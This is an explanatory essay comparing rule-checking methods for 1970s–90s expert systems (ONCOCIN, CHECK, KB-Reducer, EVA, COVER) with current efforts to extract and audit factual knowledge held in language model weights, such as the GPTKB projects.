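# What expert system knowledge base verification offers for auditing knowledge inside neural networks

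## Expert system rules, facts in neural networks, and what it means to audit them

An expert system is a computer program that uses knowledge people have written into it to give the kind of advice a human specialist would give. Most expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s stored that knowledge as production rules, which are if-then statements with one or more conditions and a conclusion. From 1982 on, researchers also built programs that checked the rules for problems, such as contradictions, redundant rules, circular chains of rules and cases that no rule covered. This work is called knowledge base verification.

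Today's language models also hold a great deal of knowledge, but they store it as numbers in a neural network, and no engineer entered it statement by statement. Whether the checks used on expert systems can help with these models depends on what those checks required. Most of the requirements can be seen in a single rule.

### A rule from a cancer clinic

ONCOCIN was an expert system that advised physicians at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients in experimental treatment programmes. The written description of each programme, or protocol, was often 40 to 60 pages long, and a major cancer centre might use 30 to 60 protocols at once. Doctors in a busy clinic tended to rely on memory for drug doses. As a result, some patients suffered undue toxicity or received too little treatment, according to Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues in *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management*.

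Rule 75 of the system sets the reduced ("attenuated") dose for every drug in MOPP and PAVe, two drug combinations for Hodgkin's disease. If the patient is starting the first cycle of treatment after an aborted one, and the blood counts give no reason to lower the dose, the attenuated dose is 75 percent of the previous dose.

The rule was stored as a short expression in the programming language LISP, with the conclusion `(CONCLUDEVALUE ATTENDOSE (PERCENTOF 75 PREVIOUSDOSE))`. A person can more or less read that, and another program could too, because every function of this kind came with a template that fixed the role of each argument. As Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe explain in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, the templates let a program work out which patients would satisfy a rule and what the rule would conclude about them.

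An expert system stores its rules and facts in a knowledge base, and a separate program, the inference engine, decides which rules fire and in what order. Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, gave two reasons for keeping them strictly apart. First, a medical expert can discuss the knowledge without discussing programming. Second, engineers can build a system for a new task by swapping in a different knowledge base. He conceded that the separation is never total, because how an engine works affects how people write rules for it.

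An engine can use a rule in either direction. Forward chaining starts from data, so when the physician enters this week's blood counts, the engine tries the rules whose conditions mention blood counts. Backward chaining starts from a goal. To find the attenuated dose, the engine tries the rules that conclude a value for it, such as Rule 75, first establishing any values missing from the rule's conditions. ONCOCIN used both methods. It also kept some rules as defaults, which it tried only after all the ordinary rules had failed, so two rules could appear contradictory when read but never conflict when the system ran.

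### What a checker can and cannot find

Suppose another ONCOCIN rule set the dose for the same patient at 50 percent. A program could find that conflict by comparing the two rules. But if the 75 percent dose is medically wrong, finding the error takes an oncologist or a clinical trial, because comparing rules can't reveal it.

Checking an expert system's rules for conflicts is verification, and judging whether their medical content is correct is validation. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, repeat the field's slogan that verification means building the system right and validation means building the right system. They point out that an expert system is both a piece of software and a model of somebody's knowledge, and that the model may be wrong even if the software passes every check. Usage varies, though, and Preece, in *Validation of Knowledge-Based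 Systems*, treats verification as part of validation and contrasts it with evaluation. For him, a verification test has a yes-or-no result, while the result of an evaluation test, such as the share of test cases that a system handled acceptably, has to be interpreted by people.

A checker lists anomalies, which are suspicious patterns in the rules. Many of them are not faults, which are actual errors in the knowledge. Suwa and his colleagues thought that only conflict was sure to be a true error. Whether redundancy does harm depends on the inference engine. ONCOCIN stopped at the first rule that produced a value, so a duplicate rule did no harm until somebody revised one copy and forgot the other. Systems in the family of MYCIN, an earlier Stanford program for infectious diseases, added up weighted evidence, so they counted the same evidence twice if a rule was duplicated. Even conflict may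 be deliberate. O'Keefe and O'Leary mention expert system tools that allow conflicting rules in order to offer several conclusions.

An anomaly can also suggest the wrong fault. *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) gives the example of two rules with the same conclusion, one with conditions A and B and the other with only A. The longer rule looks redundant, but the writer of the shorter one may have left out a condition C. In that case, the redundancy is a symptom of missing knowledge. Faults can also exist without any anomaly, so finding no anomalies doesn't prove that the rules are correct.

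Preece and his co-authors sort anomalies into four classes. Their definitions use two terms common in this literature. An environment is a set of input data for the expert system. An impermissible set is a group of statements that a domain expert declares cannot all be true at once, such as male and pregnant.

| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Incompatible conclusions follow from one valid input | Teaching assistants are staff; enrolled teaching assistants are students; an expert has declared that nobody is both |
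| Redundancy | Removing a rule or fact changes no final conclusion | Professors have PhDs; people with PhDs are graduates; professors are graduates |
| Circularity | A chain of rules leads back to its own start | Anyone with a degree is a graduate; any graduate has a degree |
| Missing knowledge | For some valid input, the system cannot reach the conclusion it should | One rule applies if P is true, another if P is false and Q is true; no rule applies if both are false |

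They call conflict "ambivalence" and missing knowledge "deficiency." A subsumed rule, which is a special case of another rule, counts as a kind of redundancy.

The line of tools begins with Davis's TEIRESIAS (1976), which helped experts to correct MYCIN, and which worked from failures. In Davis's example MYCIN names *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as a likely cause of an infection, and the expert disagrees. TEIRESIAS displays Rule 184, which produced the conclusion and which fired partly because the category of the organism was unknown. The category was unknown because every rule that might have supplied it had failed. The expert finds nothing wrong with those rules, so one must be missing, and he types it in. (Davis had made the gap himself, by deleting a rule.)

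That method needs a working system and a case that goes wrong. In *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982), Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe objected that even hundreds of test runs can rarely guarantee a knowledge base free of errors. They also noted that a new system may not run until its builders have encoded nearly all of its knowledge. Their rule checker for ONCOCIN examined the rules without running a patient case.

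Others followed within a few years. A group at Lockheed presented CHECK in Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues (1985), *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness*. The fuller account by Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues (1987), *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness*, lists circular chains and dead ends among the problems to check for. KB-Reducer, which Allen Ginsberg developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1987, traced conclusions back through whole chains of rules to the inputs behind them. Ginsberg (1988), in *Knowledge-Base Reduction*, admitted that any method with such a guarantee is intractable in the worst case, but found the approach feasible on fairly complex real knowledge bases. Lockheed intended EVA (1986–93) to check any expert system in any language, and partly succeeded. COVER, from Concordia University in Montréal and Bell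 Canada (1989–92), was by its makers' account the first tool to look for missing knowledge with a realistic amount of computation.

### How a transformer holds a fact

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The dominant design, the transformer, turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream.

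A layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Let h stand for the stream as it enters a layer. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the computation as:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between positions in the text. Each attention head computes a query, a key and a value at every position, and the better the query at one position matches the key at another, the more of the other position's value the head copies across. The MLP works on one position at a time:

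MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are matrices, grids of numbers called weights, and b₁ and b₂ are fixed offsets. W₁ maps the vector to a larger set of units called neurons. In the original design, the function σ sets negative values to zero. W₂ then turns the values that remain into a new vector, which the layer adds to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into scores for possible next tokens. Training sets all of the weights automatically, by repeatedly adjusting them so that the model predicts its training text better.

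OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* lists 36 layers and 116.8 billion parameters (weights and offsets) for gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download in August 2025. Only 5.1 billion of the parameters are active for any one token. This is because each layer has 128 alternative MLPs, confusingly called experts, and a router selects among them for each token, as OpenAI's companion page, *gpt-oss*, explains. The same page gives the width of the residual stream as 2,880 numbers. The general picture still holds for this design, since every expert reads from and writes to the same residual stream, as *Where is the Mind?* (2026) observes.

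Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, follows one fact through an idealised network that is given the text "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head copies the information "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". There, the first matrix of an MLP responds to the pair and activates a neuron for Michael Jordan, the basketball player. That neuron's outgoing weights, in the second matrix, add features such as "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player" to the stream. A feature is a direction in the space of the stream that stands for some property. Another head carries these features to the last position, and "basketball" gets a high score as the next word.

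On this account, a fact could be as small as a single weight and would closely resemble the rule "if Michael Jordan, then basketball." However, Beckmann gave each concept its own neuron only to keep the drawing legible. In trained networks, a single neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents many more features than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the concepts as "smeared" across the network. Beckmann argues, plausibly, that recall still works under superposition because the weights still link one direction to another. But each fact is then a pattern spread over many weights, and those weights also help encode other facts.

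The weights also lack anything like ONCOCIN's templates. Multiplying a vector by a matrix has two equally correct descriptions. Each output is a combination of all the inputs; or the whole result is a sum of stored rows, each scaled by one input. Under the first description the weights detect a pattern, under the second they retrieve something, and the arithmetic is identical. Beckmann proposes a measure to tell the cases apart. For an output feature k, with w_ik the weight from input feature i, it is:

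CR_k = max_i |w_ik| / Σ_i |w_ik|

A value near 1 means that one input contributes almost all of the effect, as in a rule with a single condition, while a value near 0 means that many inputs contribute. The ratio remains a proposal, and it makes sense only between features, so computing it requires first disentangling the features from the neurons.

No component of a transformer can be separated from the rest the way the knowledge base could in Davis's design. MLPs and attention correspond only partly to a knowledge base and an inference engine. Barez and colleagues describe attention as mainly routing information and MLPs as often retrieving facts, which fits that division. Beckmann, however, notes that attention heads can also recall facts and that MLPs also do much of the combining of features.

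### What an auditor wants to know

An audit examines the model's parametric knowledge, which is what the model can state from its weights alone. An auditor would first want an inventory of the facts the model holds about a subject, such as Michael Jordan or a drug.

The auditor would also want to know whether the facts are consistent with each other. A model might complete three separate prompts with the statements that Jordan played for the Chicago Bulls, that the Bulls are a basketball team, and that Jordan only ever played hockey. Each answer is fluent, and a test that checks answers one at a time could miss the contradiction if it left out the third prompt.

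Barez and colleagues stress that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot confirm that it lacks one. In 1982, the ONCOCIN group said something close to this about test runs. Looking inside the network does not automatically settle the matter either, because an analysis may find one mechanism behind a behaviour and miss others that produce it.

Researchers can also try to replace one fact in a network without changing the others. They look for the parts of the network that a given answer depends on, a step called localisation, and then change weights there. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) presents a tool for exploring both steps. After an edit, the auditor needs to know what else changed, and what should have changed but did not. A similar problem arises on a smaller scale in a rule base when someone changes a rule but forgets its duplicate.

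Checking whether each fact is true is a separate task, closer to validation. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025), a rare attempt to join the two fields, describes a program that extracts a language model's knowledge into an expert system. Its developers checked 250 of the extracted statements by hand against encyclopedic and academic sources, and concluded that the knowledge from one model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was at least 80 percent accurate. They call this verification, but O'Keefe and O'Leary probably would not have, because the statements were compared with outside sources rather than with each other. An accuracy figure does not show whether the false statements contradict the true ones, or what the extraction left out.

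Every checker from ONCOCIN's to COVER worked on rules that people had already written down. At Stanford, the engineers worked with oncologists from the protocol documents, and encoding the most complex protocol, for a form of lung cancer, took them only a month. Where no document existed, somebody had to put the knowledge into words, and Davis thought one merit of TEIRESIAS was that it could help an expert formulate a rule nobody had ever stated. Each rule was a numbered statement, so people could look up a wrong one and argue about it. With neural networks, Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Nobody wrote the fact about Jordan into the weights, so somebody has to extract it as a definite statement before any check can begin. If two extracted statements conflict, the error may lie in the network or in the extraction method.

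## How the rule checkers worked

All the checkers compared rules without running a case, but they differed in how much of the knowledge base they compared at a time. ONCOCIN's checker compared rules within small groups that set the same value, and CHECK compared every pair of rules. KB-Reducer, EVA and COVER followed whole chains of rules back to the inputs. This exposed errors that no single pair of rules contains, but it took far more computing time.

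### A table for each decision

Every ONCOCIN rule assigned a value to one parameter, such as the attenuated dose, in a specified context, such as a particular drug within a particular drug combination. Two rules could conflict only if they shared both parameter and context, so the checker grouped the rules by these and checked each group separately. For each group, it made a table of every combination of values for the parameters in the rules' conditions, and entered each rule next to the combinations that met its conditions. Two rules entered for the same combination might conflict or be redundant, and a combination with no rule suggested that one was missing.

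Suwa and colleagues published the table for seven rules that set the dose of the drug Cytoxan in a combination called CVP. In their example, someone has added one rule and deleted another, and wants to know whether the changes caused errors. The conditions involve three parameters: whether the patient's blood counts are normal enough not to call for a lower dose, the number of the current treatment cycle, and the number of cycles since significant radiation. The last two can be any whole number, but the rules mention only 1, so the program treated all other numbers as a single value. That left 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, C1 to C8. Doses are in milligrams per square metre of body surface.

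| | Counts normal? | Cycle | Cycles since radiation | Rules that apply, with the dose each sets | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 80: 250 mg/m². 76 (default): previous dose plus 50 mg/m² | None |
| C2 | No | 1 | 1 | 667 and 67: 250 mg/m², reduced for low counts | Redundancy |
| C3 | Yes | 1 | Other | 76 (default): previous dose plus 50 mg/m² | None |
| C4 | No | 1 | Other | No rule | Missing rule |
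| C5 | Yes | Other | 1 | 82: the lower of 250 mg/m² and the previous dose. 76 (default): previous dose plus 50 mg/m² | None |
| C6 | No | Other | 1 | 600: the lower of 250 mg/m² and the previous dose. 69: the same, with a reduction for low counts | Conflict |
| C7 | Yes | Other | Other | 76 (default): previous dose plus 50 mg/m² | None |
| C8 | No | Other | Other | No rule | Missing rule |

The conflict at C6 concerns a patient with low blood counts who is past the first cycle of treatment but in the first cycle after radiation. Rules 600 and 69 both apply, and only rule 69 lowers the dose because of the counts. ONCOCIN stopped at the first rule that succeeded, so the patient's dose would have depended on which rule it tried first. Rule 600 looks like the mistake, since it sets the same dose that rule 82 sets for patients with normal counts. But the checker could not detect this and reported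 only that the two rules disagreed.

Rules 667 and 67 are redundant because they give the same dose to the same patients at C2. Rules 80 and 76 give different doses at C1, but they don't conflict, because rule 76 is a default and ONCOCIN would try it only if rule 80 failed. Rule 76 has a single condition, normal blood counts, so it appears in all four combinations where the counts are normal. At C3 and C7 no other rule applies, and the program counted both as covered. A default can therefore hide a gap. If the oncologist had meant to write a special rule for C3 but forgotten, the table would look the same.

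At C4 and C8 the counts are low and no rule sets a dose. For C4 the program wrote out the missing rule in English, with its three conditions filled in and the dose left blank for the expert. TEIRESIAS had also suggested additions, but it did so by comparing a new rule with a stored summary of the conditions that similar rules used, which required a nearly complete knowledge base. ONCOCIN's checker took its columns from whatever rules existed at the time, so it could be used early.

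Comparing the rules within a table is quick, but the table can get very large. With p parameters that can each take v values, it has v^p combinations. Preece and colleagues mention a real knowledge base of 162 rules with 16 parameters and six values for each, so a complete table would have 6^16 combinations, or about 2.8 trillion. The ONCOCIN group used contexts to keep each table small, but they had those contexts only because the oncologists' protocols already divided the subject by drug and treatment. Grouping rules by the parameter they conclude doesn't always help. Preece and colleagues had two knowledge bases, of about 150 and 500 rules, in which over 90 percent of the rules concluded values for the same parameter.

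The tables also left out connections between groups of rules. Suppose M follows from L and also from N, and N follows whenever L is false. The table for M has no rule for the case where L and N are both false, so the checker reports a missing rule. But that case can never arise, because N is true whenever L is false.

### Comparing every pair of rules

CHECK did not use contexts. It compared every rule with every other and recorded the results in three grids, each with a row and a column for every rule. The "if-if" grid showed how two rules' conditions were related: the same, different, one contained in the other, or in conflict. The "then-then" grid showed the same for their conclusions. The "then-if" grid marked where one rule's conclusion appeared among another's conditions. This last grid is the dependency chart that Nguyen and colleagues describe as part of the program's output.

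Preece and colleagues illustrate the grids with six rules about a university:

1. University members who are enrolled are students.
2. Students without a BSc are undergraduates.
3. Students are undergraduates.
4. Students with a BSc are graduate students.
5. University members who are not enrolled are staff.
6. Students are enrolled.

Rules 2 and 3 have the same conclusion, and rule 2 has all of rule 3's conditions plus one more, so rule 3 subsumes it. Rules 3 and 4 conflict, since a student with a BSc would be both an undergraduate and a graduate student. Deleting rule 3 would fix both problems, but the grids don't show this because each entry covers only two rules. Somebody has to notice that rule 3 appears in both reports.

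The survey is not entirely clear about what CHECK counted as a conflict. According to its description, the two rules had to have identical conditions. But in its example of the grids, rules 3 and 4 conflict even though rule 4 has an extra condition.

The then-if grid shows a loop. Rule 1 concludes that a person is a student, rule 6 concludes from this that the person is enrolled, and rule 1 requires the person to be enrolled. CHECK found loops by treating the grid as a network of arrows between rules and searching for a path that returned to its starting point. Glover and Greenberg (1988), in *Logical Testing for Rule-Base Management*, showed that for simple implications a program can detect circular reasoning and inconsistency in time proportional to the size of the rule base. Their method tries to sort the statements so that each comes after those it depends on, which is impossible if there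 is a loop.

The dependencies also reveal conclusions that no other rule uses. If someone types PROFESOR in the conclusion of a rule, no other rule will use that conclusion, because the others all test for PROFESSOR. In *Building Validation Tools For Knowledge-Based Systems*, Stachowitz, Chang and colleagues compare such conclusions to the parts left over after someone reassembles a carburettor. CHECK also looked for values that no rule mentioned. If size can be small, medium or large, but the rules give a cost only for small and large things, the system can't infer a cost for medium ones.

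Each grid takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n rules, which is 15 for the university example and 162,165 for a knowledge base of 570 rules. A computer of the time could manage that many. But comparing rules two at a time can miss a redundancy that involves three, as in the earlier example of professors, PhDs and graduates. The rule that professors are graduates follows from the other two rules together. It shares only its condition with one and only its conclusion with the other, so comparing it with each in turn doesn't show that it is redundant.

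### Labels

KB-Reducer compared the inputs from which the rules' conclusions follow, rather than the rules themselves. Ginsberg adapted the idea from a method Johan de Kleer published in 1986 for tracking the assumptions behind a conclusion. For every conclusion, the program built a label, which lists the minimal environments, or sets of inputs, from which the conclusion follows. An environment is minimal if no input in it can be left out. So if r is enough to establish s, the label of s contains {r} and omits {r, p}, even if some rule requires both.

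Preece gives an example with four rules, in which a, b, c and d are inputs and any input the user does not supply counts as false.

1. If a or b, then p.
2. If c, then q.
3. If p and q, then r.
4. If d and not r, then not p.

KB-Reducer first sorted the rules into levels. A rule whose conditions are all inputs has level 0, and any other rule is one level above the highest rule it depends on. Rules 1 and 2 are at level 0, rule 3 is at level 1, and rule 4, which depends on whether r can be established, is at level 2. KB-Reducer then worked upwards through the levels, so that the labels of a rule's conditions were complete before it used them. Rules that form a loop can't be sorted this way, so KB-Reducer would report the loop but could not check for conflicts or redundancy until somebody removed it.

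At each rule, the program combined the labels of the conditions, deleted anything that was not minimal, and added the result to the label of the conclusion. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the labels are:

L(p) = a ∨ b

L(q) = c

L(r) = (a ∨ b) ∧ c = (a ∧ c) ∨ (b ∧ c)

L(¬r) = (¬a ∧ ¬b) ∨ ¬c

L(¬p) = (¬a ∧ ¬b ∧ d) ∨ (¬c ∧ d)

The fourth line negates the third, so r fails if a and b are both false, or if c is false. The fifth line adds d, the other condition of rule 4.

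To find a conflict, the program checks whether an environment for p and one for not p could hold at once. The environment {a} cannot hold together with {¬a, ¬b, d}, but it can hold with {¬c, d}, so the system contradicts itself for any user who enters a and d without c. Rule 1 concludes p from a. Without c there is no q, and therefore no r, so rule 4 concludes that p is false. The same happens with b in place of a. CHECK would not have caught this conflict, because the conditions of rules 1 and 4 have nothing in common.

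KB-Reducer distinguished two degrees of conflict. If one environment contained the other, it reported a contradiction. If the two were merely compatible, as here, it reported a potential contradiction, because the combined inputs might never occur. Williamson and Dahl, in *Knowledge Base Reduction for Verifying Rule Bases Containing Equations*, point out that the compatibility test catches everything the containment test does. They kept both tests in their version of the program because contradictions of the first kind tended to be the most troublesome.

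In another university example, enrolled members are students, members who teach are staff, and an expert has declared that nobody can be both. Combining the two environments gives an enrolled member who also teaches, which the program reports as a potential contradiction. If such people exist, the rules need correcting. If the university forbids the combination, the expert can declare it impermissible, and the program stops reporting it.

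To find redundancy, KB-Reducer recorded which rules had contributed to each environment. A rule was redundant if every environment it contributed was also available without it. In the professor example, if being a professor is the only input, the environment {professor} supports "graduate" both directly and through the PhD, so the program reports both "people with PhDs are graduates" and "professors are graduates" as redundant. Either rule can be removed without changing the result, but not both. COVER, by contrast, allowed environments to include any item that the user was permitted to enter, even if a rule could also conclude it. If users can enter that someone has a PhD, the rule about PhDs is needed. Whether a rule is redundant therefore depends on what users may enter as well as on the other rules.

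The original program was flawed because the rules it reported as redundant depended on the order in which it had computed the labels. Ginsberg later replaced that part of the program.

Boeing's version, KB-Reducer3, added support for equations. Suppose one rule can set a to 1, another can set a to 2, and the only rule for b sets it to 2. A rule that requires a = b can then fire only when both are 2. Williamson and Dahl had the program substitute the possible values and discard the combinations that could not occur. No program can settle every such question once the rules contain arithmetic, so they used fast heuristics. As a result, KB-Reducer3 sometimes missed an anomaly and occasionally reported an inconsistency that could not happen.

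### Proof by removal

EVA used a theorem prover, a program that searches for a logical proof of a given statement. To check whether a rule was redundant, EVA removed it and tried to derive it from the rest of the knowledge base. For "professors are graduates", it would delete the rule, add the fact that some invented person is a professor, and try to prove that this person is a graduate. The two rules about PhDs are enough to prove this. The proof assumes nothing about the person except that they are a professor, so it holds for every professor, and the deleted rule was redundant.

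To find conflicts, EVA worked backwards from a set of statements that someone had declared incompatible. Stachowitz and colleagues give the example of two rules about trucks: anything new and big is expensive, and anything broken and big is not. The prover tries to derive both "expensive" and "not expensive" for the same truck, assuming that each input it reaches is true. It ends up with the assumptions that would produce the contradiction, in this case that the truck is new, big and broken. In their design, EVA then prompts the developer to say whether such a truck is possible. If the answer is no, EVA stores the combination as incompatible and also uses it to check the facts in the knowledge base.

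EVA's search and KB-Reducer's labels produce much the same information, but they work in opposite directions. KB-Reducer found all the conflicts in a single pass over the rules, while EVA needed a separate search for each set of incompatible statements. But EVA could use knowledge about words. If it was told that a submarine is a kind of ship, it could detect that a rule for launching submarines added nothing to a rule for launching ships. It could also detect a conflict between a rule that used "sub" and one that used "submarine", if it was told that the two words mean the same thing. Someone had to supply each of these statements, because EVA could not work them out from the spelling.

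It is hard to judge how well the method coped with large systems. Preece and colleagues complain that EVA's developers did not always distinguish finished work from plans and published only toy examples and some tests on artificially generated knowledge bases.

### What the checks cost

COVER separated its fast checks from its slow ones. Its integrity check compared each condition and conclusion with lists of what the system could obtain and use, which took time proportional to the number of rules, n. Its rule check compared pairs of rules, so its time could grow with n². Preece and Shinghal report in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification* that it was faster than that in practice. Comparing conditions was most of the work, and COVER only had to do this for rules whose conclusions were equivalent or contradictory.

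The third check traces whole chains. The user picks a conclusion, and COVER works backwards to find all the environments that lead to it. If s rules conclude a value for each item and the chains are c rules long, the number of environments, e, grows roughly as:

e ∝ s^c

With five rules per item, chains of three rules give 125 environments, and chains of ten give nearly ten million. The time to find the environments grows in proportion to their number, and the time to compare them with each other grows with the square of that number. Checking one conclusion at a time reduces the number of environments, but a rule that is redundant for that conclusion may still be needed for another.

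Starting with the checks that need less computation also makes the results easier to read. Suppose two rules each conclude N from a different input, a third concludes M from N, and a fourth concludes not M from N. Only the last two rules conflict, but each can follow either of the first two. The chain checker therefore lists four chains for this one mistake, while the rule check reports one pair.

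In the worst case, KB-Reducer's labels grow even faster. Each of n inputs may be true, false or left out of an environment, so there are 3^n possible environments, or about 847 billion for just 25 inputs. Ginsberg argued that this would rarely matter, because people would have to write rules that distinguished all of those cases, and nobody had built a knowledge base nearly that large by hand. His program needed about 35,000 environments to check a knowledge base of 570 rules, and took 10 hours of processor time on a workstation. Preece considered this acceptable, since the program could run unattended and a later change should require recomputing only the labels it affected.

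Boeing's results were less encouraging. Williamson and Dahl analysed a knowledge base of 123 rules in just over five minutes, but another with 156 rules took about 120 hours. On most of the knowledge bases they tried, the program got stuck computing labels, before it had looked for any errors. They then added a way to interrupt the computation and check the rules processed so far, which let them cover roughly two-thirds of the rules in the difficult cases. An unfinished run could still find conflicts, because a conflict between some of the rules is a conflict in the whole knowledge base. It couldn't confirm a gap, because a rule the program hadn't reached might fill it.

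When Preece and Shinghal ran COVER on five real systems, they found no relation between the number of rules and the time the chain check took. None of the five came close to the worst-case time, mainly because their chains were short. Preece and Shinghal suspected that short chains were typical of expert systems, but their only evidence was experience and anecdote.

### What the checks take for granted

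All of these methods need rules whose meaning does not depend on when or how a program uses them. Preece and colleagues thought that little could be done to verify knowledge bases that mixed facts about a subject with instructions for carrying out a task. The checkers examined the rules and relied on assumptions about how the inference engine behaved. One assumption in KB-Reducer was that any rule could fire as soon as its conditions were true. ONCOCIN's default rules don't work that way, and its checker avoided a false alarm at C1 only because each rule was marked as either default or non-default.

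Most of the checkers also required conclusions to be either true or false. In a system like MYCIN, which weighs evidence, one rule may support a diagnosis and another may count against it without either being wrong. EVA had a limited check for such systems, which could flag rules that used the same evidence to conclude that a risk was high with 80 percent certainty and low with 90 percent. In language models, this problem arises for every fact. A model gives some score to both "basketball" and "hockey" as the next word in a sentence about Michael Jordan, so an auditor must decide what score counts as a statement before looking for contradictions.

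A search for missing rules also needs a finite list of values. ONCOCIN's checker could reduce all whole numbers to "1" and "other" because no rule distinguished between the other numbers. No comparable list exists for the prompts people may give a language model, and there are no written conditions from which to derive one.

Labels also depend on the assumption that adding data never reverses a conclusion. Logicians call such reasoning monotonic. If p follows from a, it must also follow from a together with anything else the user might enter, so the single environment {a} can stand for millions of larger ones. In the four-rule example, the label of "not r" has to include the condition that c is false, because supplying c could make r true. Language models aren't monotonic, and they shouldn't be. The best continuation of "Michael Jordan plays" is "basketball", but that may change if the prompt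 adds that this Michael Jordan is a professor of statistics at Berkeley. An auditor who finds a short prompt that produces a fact therefore can't assume that longer prompts containing it will produce the same fact.

Finally, experts have to supply the impermissible sets. A checker can recognise "expensive" and "not expensive" as contradictory by their form alone, but not "male" and "pregnant". Suwa and colleagues also give the example of an infant who is an alcoholic, which is ruled out by circumstances rather than by definition. The experts didn't need to think of everything in advance, because false alarms from one run showed them what to declare before the next. For a medical system with a few hundred rules, they could finish such a list. EVA's prover would need two additions to find even the small contradiction about Jordan and hockey. One is a rule that people who play for a basketball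 team play basketball, and the other is a declaration that nobody who has played basketball has only ever played hockey.

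## Getting a network's knowledge into a form that can be checked

Researchers have tried to extract checkable statements from neural networks by questioning the models, by searching the weights for where a fact is stored, and by describing parts of a network as if they were rules. With each method, an auditor who finds a contradiction has to ask whether the network already contained it or the extraction introduced it.

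An extract is faithful if it records what the network holds, whether or not that is true. In *GPTKB Studio*, Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026) had the model GPT-6-Luna list facts about San Francisco. The model placed the two wings of the Transamerica Pyramid near the building's base, but they are near the top. This is still a good extract for an audit, because the mistake is the model's own. Most published figures measure accuracy rather than faithfulness.

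### Questioning a model about everything it knows

Most tests of a model's knowledge use a fixed list of questions, so they cover only what somebody thought to ask about. *Beyond Questions* (2026) contrasts asking a model for Martin Luther King's birth date with asking it for everything it knows about him. Materialization repeats the open-ended request for one subject after another and stores the answers as triples, such as (Michael Jordan, plays sport, basketball).

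Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, did this on a large scale with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and called the resulting database GPTKB. They first asked the model for triples about the engineer Vannevar Bush, and it returned several, including his affiliation with MIT. The model then sorted the objects of those triples into named entities, such as MIT, and everything else, such as dates and descriptive phrases. They asked about each new entity in the same way and continued for ten layers. The choice of Bush hardly mattered, since the process reached Alan Turing in two steps and Kyoto in three.

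The raw triples were full of duplicates, because the model might write "instanceOf" in one answer and "isA" in another. To merge relation names, a program sorted them by frequency and compared each one with all the more frequent ones. It measured similarity with embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text. If the most similar name was close enough, the program merged the rarer name into it. For a relation r that occurs f(r) times, where f_max is the count for the most common relation, the required similarity was:

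threshold(r) = 1.4 × log f(r) / log f_max, kept between 0.75 and 0.95

The program used a lower threshold for rare names, so it merged them more readily. Duplicate entities were harder to deal with. The program looked for them only among people, and merged two entries if they had the same birth date, similar names and 30 percent of their triples in common.

In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models available in mid-2025. Merging cut 936,000 relation names to 381,000, and 220,000 classes (kinds of thing, such as "film") to 32,000. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) built GPTKB 2.0 from GPT-5.1 with a different way of merging.

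| | GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model questioned | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Cost | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| Time | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |
| Triples judged true by a program | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |

To judge a triple, a program searched the web for its subject and object, and a language model compared the triple with the results. For the first GPTKB, the program rated 61 percent of the triples "plausible", meaning the search results neither confirmed nor contradicted them. For v1.5, it judged 19.5 percent false. People who checked 100 of the v1.5 triples by hand found 75 percent correct and 14 percent incorrect. They could not decide about the rest, mostly because they could not tell what the triples meant.

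Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, also put the overall accuracy of v1.5 at 75 percent and contrast it with the 90.2 percent that OpenAI reported for GPT-4.1 on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. The figures measure different things, because the exam lists the right answer among the options. Accuracy did not fall as the questioning moved further from Vannevar Bush, even though fewer of the subjects appeared in Wikidata, a volunteer-maintained public database.

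### Errors made by the model and errors made by the extraction

The audit also gives a rough idea of where the errors came from. Ghosh and colleagues collected 50 triples they could not verify. In 32, the object was wrong, usually because the model had named something related. One triple lists William McKinley as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district, when he had represented the 17th. Another nine had subjects that were obscure, ambiguous or nonexistent. The last nine had a relation that made no sense, probably because the program had merged relations that did not belong together. In one, a television series "has method" tt0078588, its identifier in a film database.

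So at least some of the faults, perhaps a fifth, come from the extraction. These faults matter more for consistency checks than their proportion suggests, because a bad merge affects every triple that uses the merged name. For instance, the program merged "founder" and "founder of", so a person can be recorded as the founder of a company and the company as the founder of the person. A checker would then report a contradiction that was not in GPT-4.1's output.

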